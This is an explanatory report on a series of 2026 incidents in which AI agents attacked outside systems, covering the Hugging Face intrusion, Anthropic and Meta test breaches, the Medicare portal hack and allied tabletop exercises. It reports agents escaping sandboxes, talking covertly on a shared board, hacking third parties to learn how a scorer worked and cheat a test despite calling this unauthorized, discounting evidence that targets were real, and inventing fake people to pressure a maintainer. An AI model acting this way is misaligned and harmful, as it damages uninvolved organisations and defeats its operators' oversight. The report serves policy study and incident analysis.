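# International responses to a cyberattack by a rogue AI agent: coordination among allies and responsibility for the harm

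## What is a rogue AI agent, and what have such agents done so far?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or other software. If asked to collect figures from a set of websites, for example, the agent works out which pages to open, which programs to run and what to try when something fails. A rogue AI agent is one that takes harmful actions that neither its developer (the company that trained the underlying model) nor its operator (whoever runs the agent and gives it its task, which may be the same company) ordered or wanted. An agent can be rogue in this sense without being conscious or malicious.

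During 2026 several such agents broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with their tasks. An agent that a company runs in one country can damage systems in another, and governments must then decide how they and their allies should respond and who is responsible for the harm. The existing rules fit these cases badly because their drafters had in mind states that give orders, soldiers who carry them out and criminals who act for their own ends, not agents that nobody told to attack.

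Part of the trouble is that "attribution" has three senses. Technical attribution means tracing an attack to its source. Political attribution means a government publicly naming a culprit. Legal attribution means treating conduct as the act of a state under international law. Investigators can trace an attack to a certain company's test servers without settling whether any state is legally responsible for it.

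### Four cases that are easy to confuse

Headlines put the label "rogue AI" on at least four different situations.

In the most familiar case, a person uses AI to attack. The agent does what its operator wants, and the human is the culprit. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a probable example, a malicious agent that was recruiting other agents for a cryptomining operation. Although the headline calls the agent rogue, mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines normally makes money for somebody, and if a person launched the agent for that purpose, it was a tool rather than a rogue agent.

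An outsider may also hijack an agent that belongs to someone else. One method is prompt injection, in which the outsider hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The recruited machines in the cryptomining story seem to be examples of such hijacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, caught an agent trying to plant such instructions where other AI systems might pick them up, according to its *Incident Report*. A hijacked agent technically meets the definition of a rogue agent, since its developer and operator wanted no harm, but there is usually a culprit to look for.

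A harder case is an agent that exceeds its task. The operator assigns legitimate work, nobody interferes with the agent, and it does harm while doing the work. This has happened many times, and nearly all the incidents in the rest of this history are of this kind.

Finally, an agent might keep running beyond anyone's control. To do this, it would have to copy its model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces) and its supporting software to machines that neither its developer nor its operator can switch off. No one has publicly documented an agent doing this. The agents of July 2026 got into other companies' systems, but OpenAI could still shut their models down once it knew what they were doing.

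### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The attack on it was the first publicly known case of AI models escaping their test environment and hacking another company, according to *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank CNAS.

The incident began on July 7, when OpenAI started a large run of ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. Each agent received a program with a particular flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

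OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). There had been warnings. In May, agents in training had found ways to exchange notes and reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, but the people who led the repair did not realize that agents had been using the service to talk to one another.

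On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages for other agents and asked for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board as of July 13. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.) About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market but had reduced safeguards here.

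The attack itself took about three days:

- On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them on the board.
- On July 11 agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server, then began running their own commands there. Hundreds dropped other projects to join in.
- Early on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process probably killed them, and not that they had finished.
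- On July 13 Hugging Face locked out those that remained.

Hugging Face, the victim, ended the intrusion before OpenAI, the operator, knew about it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack only on July 20 and disclosed this the next day.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents took four private code repositories, credentials for Hugging Face's live systems and a limited amount of internal data. Agents had run code on 41 of the platform's servers. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Such tampering could have spread the damage widely. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

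The agents' "motive" here means only what their written reasoning and actions point to. Agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but their reasoning assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained by the wrong route. Hugging Face looked like a place to find clues about that scorer. Wijk and colleagues therefore conclude that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scoring worked, more than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions online. In both accounts, the goal was to cheat on a test. OpenAI's scorer never actually checked how the agents obtained their flags, so they could have submitted them on the first day and received full marks.

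Neither account suggests that the agents set out to damage Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical and joined anyway, because they reasoned that it would help their "peers". OpenAI published one agent's reasoning, which includes the line "This is arguably unauthorized."

The count of agents deserves more confidence than the account of their motives. OpenAI supplied all the data and set the period under study, though it and the investigators agreed on the questions together. The investigators traced a random sample of messages back to their senders and concluded that the transcripts they had covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13. To assess motive, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to sift the transcripts, because no human team could have read them all in six days. GPT-5.6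 Sol is one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

### What other developers and testers found

The Hugging Face case was the first to become public, but at least one other had happened earlier. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own records. On July 30 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. In the case with the most serious impact, Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.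 In another, Claude published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic first judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because Claude's reasoning kept describing the targets as simulated. It reversed that judgment in a longer assessment, which disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, and concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively, in ways that let them continue. The most telling experiment concerned Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious code. Researchers replayed the episode with the record edited to make it clearer that the target was real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The reversal matters for assigning blame after a future attack, because a developer's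 early statement about what its agent "believed" may not hold up under a proper investigation.

The next case involved Meta. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) dates the story to August 6, and a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. In a statement carried by WDBO, Meta said that a misconfiguration during testing by the contractor Irregular had let the model onto the internet, where it exploited a weakness in another company's service. Irregular was also involved in Anthropic's cases, which complicates any scheme that assigns responsibility to a single company.

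The British case differs in that the operator, AISI, was part of a government and had given its agents internet access on purpose, so nothing escaped. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several fake people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but a human reviewer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it.

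In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the scenario in simulation to test whether the agent "knew" that the people affected were real. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, on grounds that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

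All these agents were taking hacking tests with their safeguards lowered. In September, Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quoted a New York Times report of at least four more incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked, or tried to hack, government and university websites. In the May case, the agent's assignment was simple data retrieval, not a hacking test. An OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, which made an American company's software a concern for a foreign government.

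These are the incidents that someone noticed and chose to publish. The true number is probably higher, because at least two victims of Claude's intrusions had not noticed them.

### An example: states A, B and C

A hypothetical case makes the legal questions easier to follow. A company in state A runs an AI agent, which copies itself to rented servers in state B. From there it cuts the power in state C, an ally of A. Nobody ordered the agent to do this, whether the company, a government or an outside hacker.

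State A is the home state, where the company is based. State B is the host state, where the servers are located. State C is the victim state.

As of December 2026, no known incident has reached the scale of the example, but parts of it have happened. Agents have attacked outside systems without orders, and in July they used a compromised application on a third company's cloud service as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. The other parts remain hypothetical. No public report shows an agent setting up a working copy of itself beyond its operator's reach, and Anthropic says that Claude did not try to do so in the three incidents it first disclosed. No known rogue agent has cut off a power supply either. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) reports that human saboteurs were attacking Germany's electricity infrastructure while researchers were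 counting 18,000 posts that self-described OpenAI agents had left on an obscure German wiki.

The example deliberately leaves open several facts, each of which changes C's legal position. The company may have taken every reasonable precaution or ignored months of warnings. It may have trained the model itself or licensed it from a developer elsewhere. State B may not know the servers exist, or it may have received an urgent request to shut them down and done nothing. The agent may have stopped by the time C's engineers trace the attack, or it may still be running.

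## How did Australia respond when an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal?

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's national health insurance system. One of its websites, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, let anyone look up overall figures on health spending and drug subsidies. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the server behind the public page. It did little damage, but software belonging to a company in one country had entered an allied government's computers without permission. The incident is probably the closest real counterpart so far to the dealings between states A and C in the example above.

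### What the agent did

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that OpenAI's research team was using the agent to research public spending on medicines (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it was not taking a hacking test.

The most detailed chronology is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23. It puts the break-in at around 4 to 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian eastern time. In the United States it was still June 18, which is why both dates appear in print. (The Associated Press story in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) has July 18, which is a mistake.)

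The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI later explained in an email to Services Australia that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password. The agent used this to read parts of the internal program files and settings and to get a list of files. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or login credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in.

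The government gave much the same account. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data, and said the information had since become public. This is more reassuring about the data than about the server. Anyone who can make a government server run commands has a strong foothold in it, whatever is stored there, and a human attacker could have used the same flaw to look for more valuable data.

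By early October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

### How the news reached the prime minister

OpenAI came across the breach while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. From there the news travelled slowly (dates are Australian):

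- By August 12 OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after a review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs.
- On September 10, at 2:42 a.m., OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability". It wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed the message that day.
- On September 11, at 2:12 p.m., the agency's cybersecurity team found the email during a daily sweep of the inbox.
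- On September 14, after a weekend, the team began checking whether the flaw was real.
- On September 15 it confirmed the flaw. The agency then told the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency.
- Around September 19, nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute.
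- On September 22 OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing. Until then the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had done, according to Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia.
- On September 24 Albanese made the breach public.

About 92 days passed between the break-in and the weekend when the prime minister's office heard about it. OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days of this delay, and its security team had a record of the incident for at least 29 of them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected.

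Canberra's nine days are harder to judge. The email described a vulnerability, so the cybersecurity team checked that the flaw existed and started fixing it, which is a sensible way to handle a bug report. A minister who heard that a foreign company's agent had been inside a government server would have asked different questions, but the message took more than a week to reach anyone likely to ask them. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* (2026), from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, similarly found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious cyber activity but were not designed to recognise an incident of this kind. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early on.

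The tabled messages show that government staff also feared OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready to. A government that learns of an attack from the company whose agent carried it out may not control when its citizens find out.

### Rebuke, review and apology

Albanese was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, and so was OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The two spoke by phone before Albanese faced the press. Albanese said he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" and had complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. Marles, the acting prime minister, compared the data to something behind a fence that was not particularly high. He was troubled that the agent had climbed the fence without being asked to.

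Political attribution was unusually easy in this case. Australia named OpenAI, the company agreed, and neither suggested that a person had wanted the break-in to happen. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a later press release in which the prime minister's office used the phrase "a rogue AI agent".

Albanese set up a taskforce under his department to conduct an urgent review. Its other members were the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. He also referred the incident to parliament's committee on AI and asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to bring in the federal police. In early October the government was still considering whether the hack had broken Australian law.

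OpenAI apologised on September 28. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation, and that it should have handled its response better. It said the model was for internal use only and had lacked the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). It also promised a taskforce of its own, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported. This taskforce is separate from the government's. Albanese's tone had softened by then, and he described the company as very constructive and open since the breach came to light.

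The parliamentary hearing took place in Sydney on October 6. Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon, who opened with another apology (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated, would monitor models more closely during training, and was searching its records back to November 2025 for other breaches. He concluded that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

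On November 10 the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator, to come with its planned AI legislation. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among the recommendations, but the review recommends only that the government "consider" such a duty.

All the measures that Albanese announced in New York concerned either OpenAI or Australia's own institutions. His opening statement described a conversation with Altman but mentioned none with the US government. In public, Australia therefore handled the breach as a dispute with a company. It may also have approached the US government privately. Allies often raise awkward matters through embassies or intelligence agencies without announcing it, and Albanese said that anything touching national security would stay confidential.

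### Does it matter that the company was American?

The day after the announcement, Cory Alpert, a University of Melbourne researcher who had worked in the Biden White House, argued that the breach should change how allies think about each other's technology. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* (2026), he notes that the White House offers American AI to allies as "trusted technology", which assumes that a company's home country is a reliable guide to how its AI will behave. In this case, an American company's agent broke into an ally's network, and nothing suggests that Washington or OpenAI ordered it to. Alpert concludes that a friendly relationship with the people behind a system does not predict what the system will do.

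Alpert also argues that if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese organisation, Australia would "rightfully" have assumed that an adversary had chosen to attack. But an AI agent may commit a hostile act that no human decided on. Australia had weeks to work out what had happened, but leaders in a more urgent crisis might have minutes, and they could mistake an accident for an attack.

The word "rightfully" seems too strong for the argument. If an American agent can break into a government server without anyone deciding that it should, so can a Chinese one, and Australia would then be wrong to assume a deliberate attack. Alpert makes the same point elsewhere in the article about hostile acts from any source. If this is right, nationality has become weaker evidence of intent for adversaries as well as for friends, though it is still some evidence because adversaries do order intrusions.

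Alpert's other main example also supports less than it might seem to. According to the article, an AI-generated intelligence report wrongly stated that China was shipping nuclear weapon components through the Middle East, and US forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials caught the error. This is a good reason to fear misreadings in a crisis, but the AI misinformed people who were about to make a decision themselves, which is a different problem from an agent acting without a human decision.

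A sceptic could reasonably argue that the Medicare breach was an ordinary corporate security failure and has little to do with the alliance. OpenAI ran a model without its usual safeguards, let it use the internet, and took almost two months to notice that the model had hacked a government website. Services Australia had a serious flaw in a public-facing system. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", and Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, wrote of gaps in the country's cyber defences. The 2024 audit *Management of cyber security incidents* had already found Services Australia poorly placed to keep operating or to recover after a significant cyber incident.

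If the sceptic is right, the remedies are familiar ones, such as fixing the flaws, monitoring the models and reporting sooner. Being based in an allied country has never guaranteed that a company's products will work. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, including in Australia, and it would have been odd to treat that as a problem with the alliance.

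The sceptic has the better account of who was at fault. People at OpenAI and Services Australia made the mistakes that allowed the breach, and they were mistakes of a kind that security staff already know how to look for. (OpenAI does have an interest in this version. At the hearing Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, which moves some of the burden onto the victims.)

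But the Medicare agent differed from CrowdStrike's bad update, which crashed machines, because it behaved like a human intruder. When it was refused access, it looked for another way in, found a flaw and used it. Investigators who find traces like that on a government server normally infer that somebody wanted to get in, and then ask who. One journalist in New York asked Albanese whether a state was behind the breach. The usual inference would have been wrong in this case, which is enough to support Alpert's point about intent, even if the underlying failure was mundane.

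Alpert gives too little credit to jurisdiction in explaining what happened afterwards. Altman took the prime minister's call. OpenAI handed over details of the flaw, briefed officials and sent a senior executive to Australia to answer questions in public. Australia might have got none of this from a company in a hostile state. How much the alliance contributed is hard to tell, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to help. Pearlman notes that the big AI companies want public acceptance for the data centres and research labs they are building up in Australia. The government's review seems to rely on this commercial motive, recommending that Australia encourage AI companies to do research and training there to "maximise leverage" over them. This leverage has limits, as Altman's absence from the hearing showed, and a smaller or poorer victim state would have less of it.

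### Notification between allies

Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The five countries' security ministers met in Australia on August 25 and 26, according to Tony Burke's *Transcript* (2026) of a press conference he gave as home affairs minister. By then, OpenAI had had the Medicare breach on record for about two weeks. Australia could not have raised it at the meeting, because OpenAI's email did not arrive until two weeks later.

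That left OpenAI to decide when to tell Australia, whom to tell and how to describe the problem. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not written. The notice also depended on luck, because OpenAI reviewed its records only after other agents' attack on Hugging Face made headlines.

Faster reporting would have solved part of this. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". But a company can only report a breach once it has discovered it. In the Medicare case, reporting that quickly would have saved about a month, and OpenAI would still have been unaware of what its agent had done for most of the first two months. Discovering breaches is also expensive. By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models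 search roughly 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

OpenAI's choice of recipient also mattered. It wrote to the agency that owned the website, which is normal practice for a software flaw, and the agency could repair the flaw. But nobody there was responsible for considering what the incident meant for relations with another country. Kwon conceded that OpenAI should have used channels that reached several parts of government at once. The review recommends that technical agencies share information with the National Cyber Security Coordinator sooner. Either change would have helped and could be made without a treaty.

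The breach was so small that the case supports few further conclusions. The agent had stopped long before the Australian government heard of it, so Australia never had to ask anyone in the United States to switch it off. OpenAI volunteered that the agent was its own, so investigators did not have to work out whose it was, which would have been the hardest part of their job. Nobody was hurt. The case is therefore a poor guide to how Australia would treat an American company whose agent had blacked out Sydney, or to whether the US government would restrain that company or protect it. OpenAI's email also went unread for almost 36 hours, which made no difference because the agent had stopped in June, but an agent still inside the network could have done a great deal in that time.

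## What did officials do in simulated rogue AI crises?

No government has yet faced a large attack by a rogue AI agent that is still running. The best evidence on how one would behave comes from tabletop exercises, in which people play ministers or senior officials and talk through an invented crisis. The exercise closest to this scenario is Robot Insurgency, which RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times over two months from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes the results.

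### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. They spoke for their assigned departments but did not have to imitate the real office-holders. After a briefing, they could question an expert, then discussed courses of action and what to recommend to the president. RAND analysts later went through the notes to find the questions on which participants' decisions had depended.

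In turn one, a cyberattack hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems across the United States, and 26 people died in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible.

Turn two was set a week later. Participants learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

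The exercise scales up the example of states A, B and C to the whole world, with the United States as one of many victim states. It is mostly about what a victim state does after an attack. It offers little on who should answer for the harm, because the published scenario names no developer, operator or home state.

### Three suspects and three responses

In all four runs, participants spent turn one debating who was behind the attack, and in particular whether China was involved. What they wanted to do depended on the answer:

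- If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had launched it, they thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI agent had launched it, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly, so that the two countries could lock down networks before the agent spread further.

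Participants saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait to pre-empt China while asking China to cooperate closely against a rogue agent on both countries' networks. An adviser who did not know the culprit would have to pick one response and risk making the others impossible.

The sharpest conflict is over whether to treat China as the enemy or as a partner. If Washington asks Beijing for help and Beijing turns out to be the attacker, Washington has lost time and given away some of what it knows, which could be dangerous if an invasion of Taiwan is about to begin. If Washington mobilises against China and the culprit turns out to be an agent, it has antagonised the partner it most needs and may have started a war, while the agent is still spreading. The second mistake is worse, which seems to favour asking first, at least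 for a few days. But participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, and an agent that is still running would keep attacking.

The three suspects can also overlap. If a Chinese company's agent went rogue without orders from anyone, "China" and "a rogue agent" would both be partly right. Participants seem to have recognized this, because they asked for a way to trace an agent to its origin or owner and a separate way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

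They also looked for "no-regret" steps, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They named three:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military systems such as command and communications;
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised;
- preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

These measures are sensible, but countries mainly carry them out at home. If the compromised data centre is in another country, isolating it requires that country's help, and the diplomatic problem returns. Participants were unsure that the United States could manage a shutdown even on its own territory. They did not know which machines were most at risk, and noted that many robots may have come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate too.

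### What participants wished they had

Every group wanted to set up a back channel to China about rogue AI agents before a crisis, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. Every group also wanted diplomatic plans ready to use, since international cooperation would be hard to arrange from scratch in a week.

One group warned that an agent that had spread this far would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so governments would need a separate means of communication that they could trust. In AISI's hacking test, an agent invented several people to put pressure on a software maintainer. A capable agent inside a phone or email network might try the same with officials, and a back channel is of little use if neither side can be sure who is on the other end.

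In turn two, all the groups wanted to attack the agent but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area and could knock out a hospital's servers along with the agent's. Participants also asked for rules of engagement, meaning instructions set in advance on when and how to act against such an opponent.

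The officials also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the confusion, and they asked for flexible ways to deter it. This is reasonable, but it conflicts somewhat with the back channel. Washington would be warning Beijing off and asking for its help in the same week, and Beijing might well take the request as a ruse or the warning as a threat. The after-action report lists both requests but doesn't explain how to combine them.

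Participants disagreed openly about public messaging in the two groups that discussed it. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

### European officials on the home state's side

Exercises in Europe came closer to the position of state A, where the company is based. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three sessions that RAND Europe developed with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. Senior German, Dutch and French officials, fifteen to twenty per session, played cabinet members.

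The crisis centred on FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model. The players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. Criminals were using FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, so the scenario involved misuse by people rather than a rogue agent. In the second turn, an equally capable model from a competitor appeared, with few safety constraints. It was open-weight, so anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. After that, government pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

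Officials found it hard to act against a company their government had championed, because doing so meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting the political and economic consequences of turning against a national asset. The Medicare breach left open whether a home state would restrain its company or protect it. The European sessions suggest that even a well-meaning home state might hesitate. Those sessions involved criminals whom everybody wanted to stop, so a home state could hesitate more if the company itself had run the agent and faced the blame.

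The officials could not reliably assess the model's risks themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them, much as the Australian government depended on OpenAI after the Medicare breach. Participants also lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds beforehand.

The officials debated whether allies should keep threat intelligence within small trusted groups or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. Keeping it within a trusted group leaves other countries exposed, and an attacker can use their servers as a base. Sharing it widely may reveal to hostile hackers which flaws are still open. The case for sharing widely seems stronger with a rogue agent than with criminals, because a rival government has less reason to shelter an agent that could attack that government's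 networks too. But details of an unrepaired flaw would be just as useful to the rival's spies in either case.

Like the American players, the Europeans found international negotiations too slow for the crisis and wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly. The two groups faced different scenarios and played different governments, so their agreement on this point is better evidence than either set of exercises alone.

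### What other exercises add

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran three games about deadly cyberattacks by states. They are useful here because certainty about the attacker varied between them. As Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri (2025) describe in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, senior experts again played a Principals Committee:

- In the Russia game, an attack on the power grid led indirectly to a few deaths. Private security firms disagreed about the culprit, and US intelligence had reached no conclusion.
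- In the China game, an attack on a Chicago water plant poisoned thousands of people and killed some, while China was quarantining Taiwan. Intelligence agencies blamed China with low confidence.
- In the Iran game, an attack breached the Hoover Dam and killed thousands. Intelligence agencies blamed Iran with high confidence.

Players acted more slowly when they had doubts. In the Russia game, one player wondered how Washington could persuade its allies that a forceful response was justified. In the Iran game, where there was no such doubt and far more people died, players moved immediately to military strikes. Expecting allies to want proof therefore made players more cautious in these games.

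The China game is more worrying. The evidence was also weak, but the move against Taiwan seemed to make players less inclined to question who had poisoned Chicago, though one player urged the others not to overreact until they were certain. If a rogue agent attacked an American city during a real confrontation with China, officials might blame China too readily for the same reason, when a mistake would be especially dangerous.

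Most players in all three games also said that the attacker's intent did not matter. "We have to deal with results, so I care less about their intent," said one in the Iran game, who wanted to change Iran's view of the risks. Ignoring intent makes sense against a government that ordered an attack and might order another, but it makes much less sense against an agent that nobody ordered to attack, since punishing its home state would not stop the agent. The RAND players, whose scenario involved a rogue agent, wanted to know whether the attack was an accident. Harding and colleagues caution that they ran few games and changed the death toll, the opponent and the level of certainty at the same time, so nobody can say which of these caused the differences between games.

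A later CSIS game shows how readily planners assume that a state is behind an AI-driven attack. On July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, members of two congressional committees played against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. CSIS's *Red Kraken* opens with the Hugging Face case as a sign of a new age, but the agent in the game represented the Chinese government, so the players did not have to ask whether anyone had ordered the attack. Their task was to divide their defences among ports, railways, logistics software and other targets.

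Two smaller exercises involved a possible loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one held in Washington in April 2025. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about an incident at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. Some of them played China, a role nobody had in the RAND runs. The published account doesn't report what participants decided, only the difficulties they had and the reaction of one attendee, Peter Huang, that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual".

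The other was a Washington exercise based on *AI 2027*, a written scenario about the rapid development of superhuman AI. In *could a single rogue ai destroy humanity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a participant reports that the players got countries to cooperate and unplugged the servers everywhere, but that this took a few months. By then copies of the AI were hiding on a few other computers, and the players judged that they had lost. This is one person's recollection of a game about an AI far more capable than any known rogue agent. Still, getting countries to cooperate was a separate problem in the game from getting them to cooperate in time, a distinction the RAND participants tended not to make.

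Canadian officials approached the problem as long-term planning. In March 2025, about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, attended a workshop held by the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. They considered five futures, including one in which nobody could control superintelligent AI. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that rival AI powers will probably have to cooperate and that, if those powers are unwilling for now, other governments should lay the foundations for agreements they could join later. Middle-sized allies could therefore start this work before the United States and China are ready to take part.

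### How far to trust the exercises

RAND ran Robot Insurgency only four times and made small changes between runs. Its sister exercise about an AI-designed virus had ten runs and 119 participants (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*).

Most of the players were not officials either. The report's table lists 17 of the 50 as current or former government principals or staff and 33 as analysts, 15 of them junior. The third run had one official and eleven analysts, while the fourth had only officials. The report does not compare the groups, but it usually gives the number of groups that raised a point. Findings from all four runs, such as the debate over attribution and the wish for a channel to China, therefore apply to the officials-only group as well. Only one group raised the concern about compromised telecommunications, and the report does not show whether experienced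 officials shared it.

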